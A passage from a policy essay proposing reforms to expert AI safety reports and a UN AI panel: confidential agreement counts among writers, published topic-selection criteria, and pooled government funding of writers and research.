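Counting how many writers agree with each main claim might work better than an essay. The secretariat could ask each of the 33 writers in confidence how far they agreed with the ten most important claims in the Safety Report, then publish the totals. A minister might learn that 31 writers agreed with one claim and only 18 with another, even though the report stated both with equal confidence. Writers could slant their answers to influence the totals, but 330 short answers would still reveal more about the range of opinion on the team than anything now in print. Over several editions, the counts would also show whether replacing some of the writers changed the result.

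### A stated method for choosing topics

Requiring writers to publish how they choose topics would address the effect of their shared outlook on what the report covers. Before drafting, they would list the subjects they had considered, their selection criteria and each subject's score. For the 2026 Safety Report, this would have meant explaining why abusive fake images met the criteria but the largest models' electricity consumption did not.

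The choice of criteria can decide how risks rank. If a team ranks them by expected deaths, a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as 8 million deaths, 800 times as many as a harm certain to kill 10,000. If the team ranks by strength of evidence instead, the extinction risk drops below the certain harm. Anyone who knows roughly how the risks will score can pick the criteria that give the order they want. The writers should therefore settle the criteria before they score anything, and the government nominees could approve them.

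The UN Panel needs such a method most for its thematic briefs, which Oweke says get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel says it released its brief on loss of control as an "advance unedited version" during the General Assembly's High-Level Week. A scoring exercise could have delayed the brief until it was no longer useful. A standing rule would be quicker. For example, the Panel could be required to report on any incident in which an AI system causes harm outside the organisation running it. That rule would also make the Panel cover incidents that interest its co-chairs less, such as a chatbot's part in a suicide.

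### Pooled funding

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no single government's money supports a particular output. This would protect the UN Panel from its donors' influence, but it would not address the grants that funded its members' training, which is where critics of effective altruism think the tilt begins. Donors who cannot choose what they pay for may give less. They could also seek influence by lending staff instead of sending money, so the fund would have to cover in-kind help too.

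A pool would be more relevant to the Safety Report if it paid the writers. If each of the 33 spent a quarter of a year on an edition, at a full cost of £100,000 a year, the bill would be:

33 × 0.25 × £100,000 = £825,000

The working time and cost are assumptions, but participating governments could easily share even three times that amount. No writer would then need a safety donor to fund their work on the report. But most would later return to an employer that might need the donor's next grant, so government pay would reduce their dependence without ending it.

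Only research funding could change who becomes an expert. Governments and private donors could pay into a fund and let a public research council choose the projects, with some money reserved for people who doubt that loss of control is likely. The council would be slower than Coefficient Giving, and if it relied on established specialists to review applications, it might fund many of the same people. The fund would also come too late for the present panels. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI, before a student funded now would finish a doctorate.
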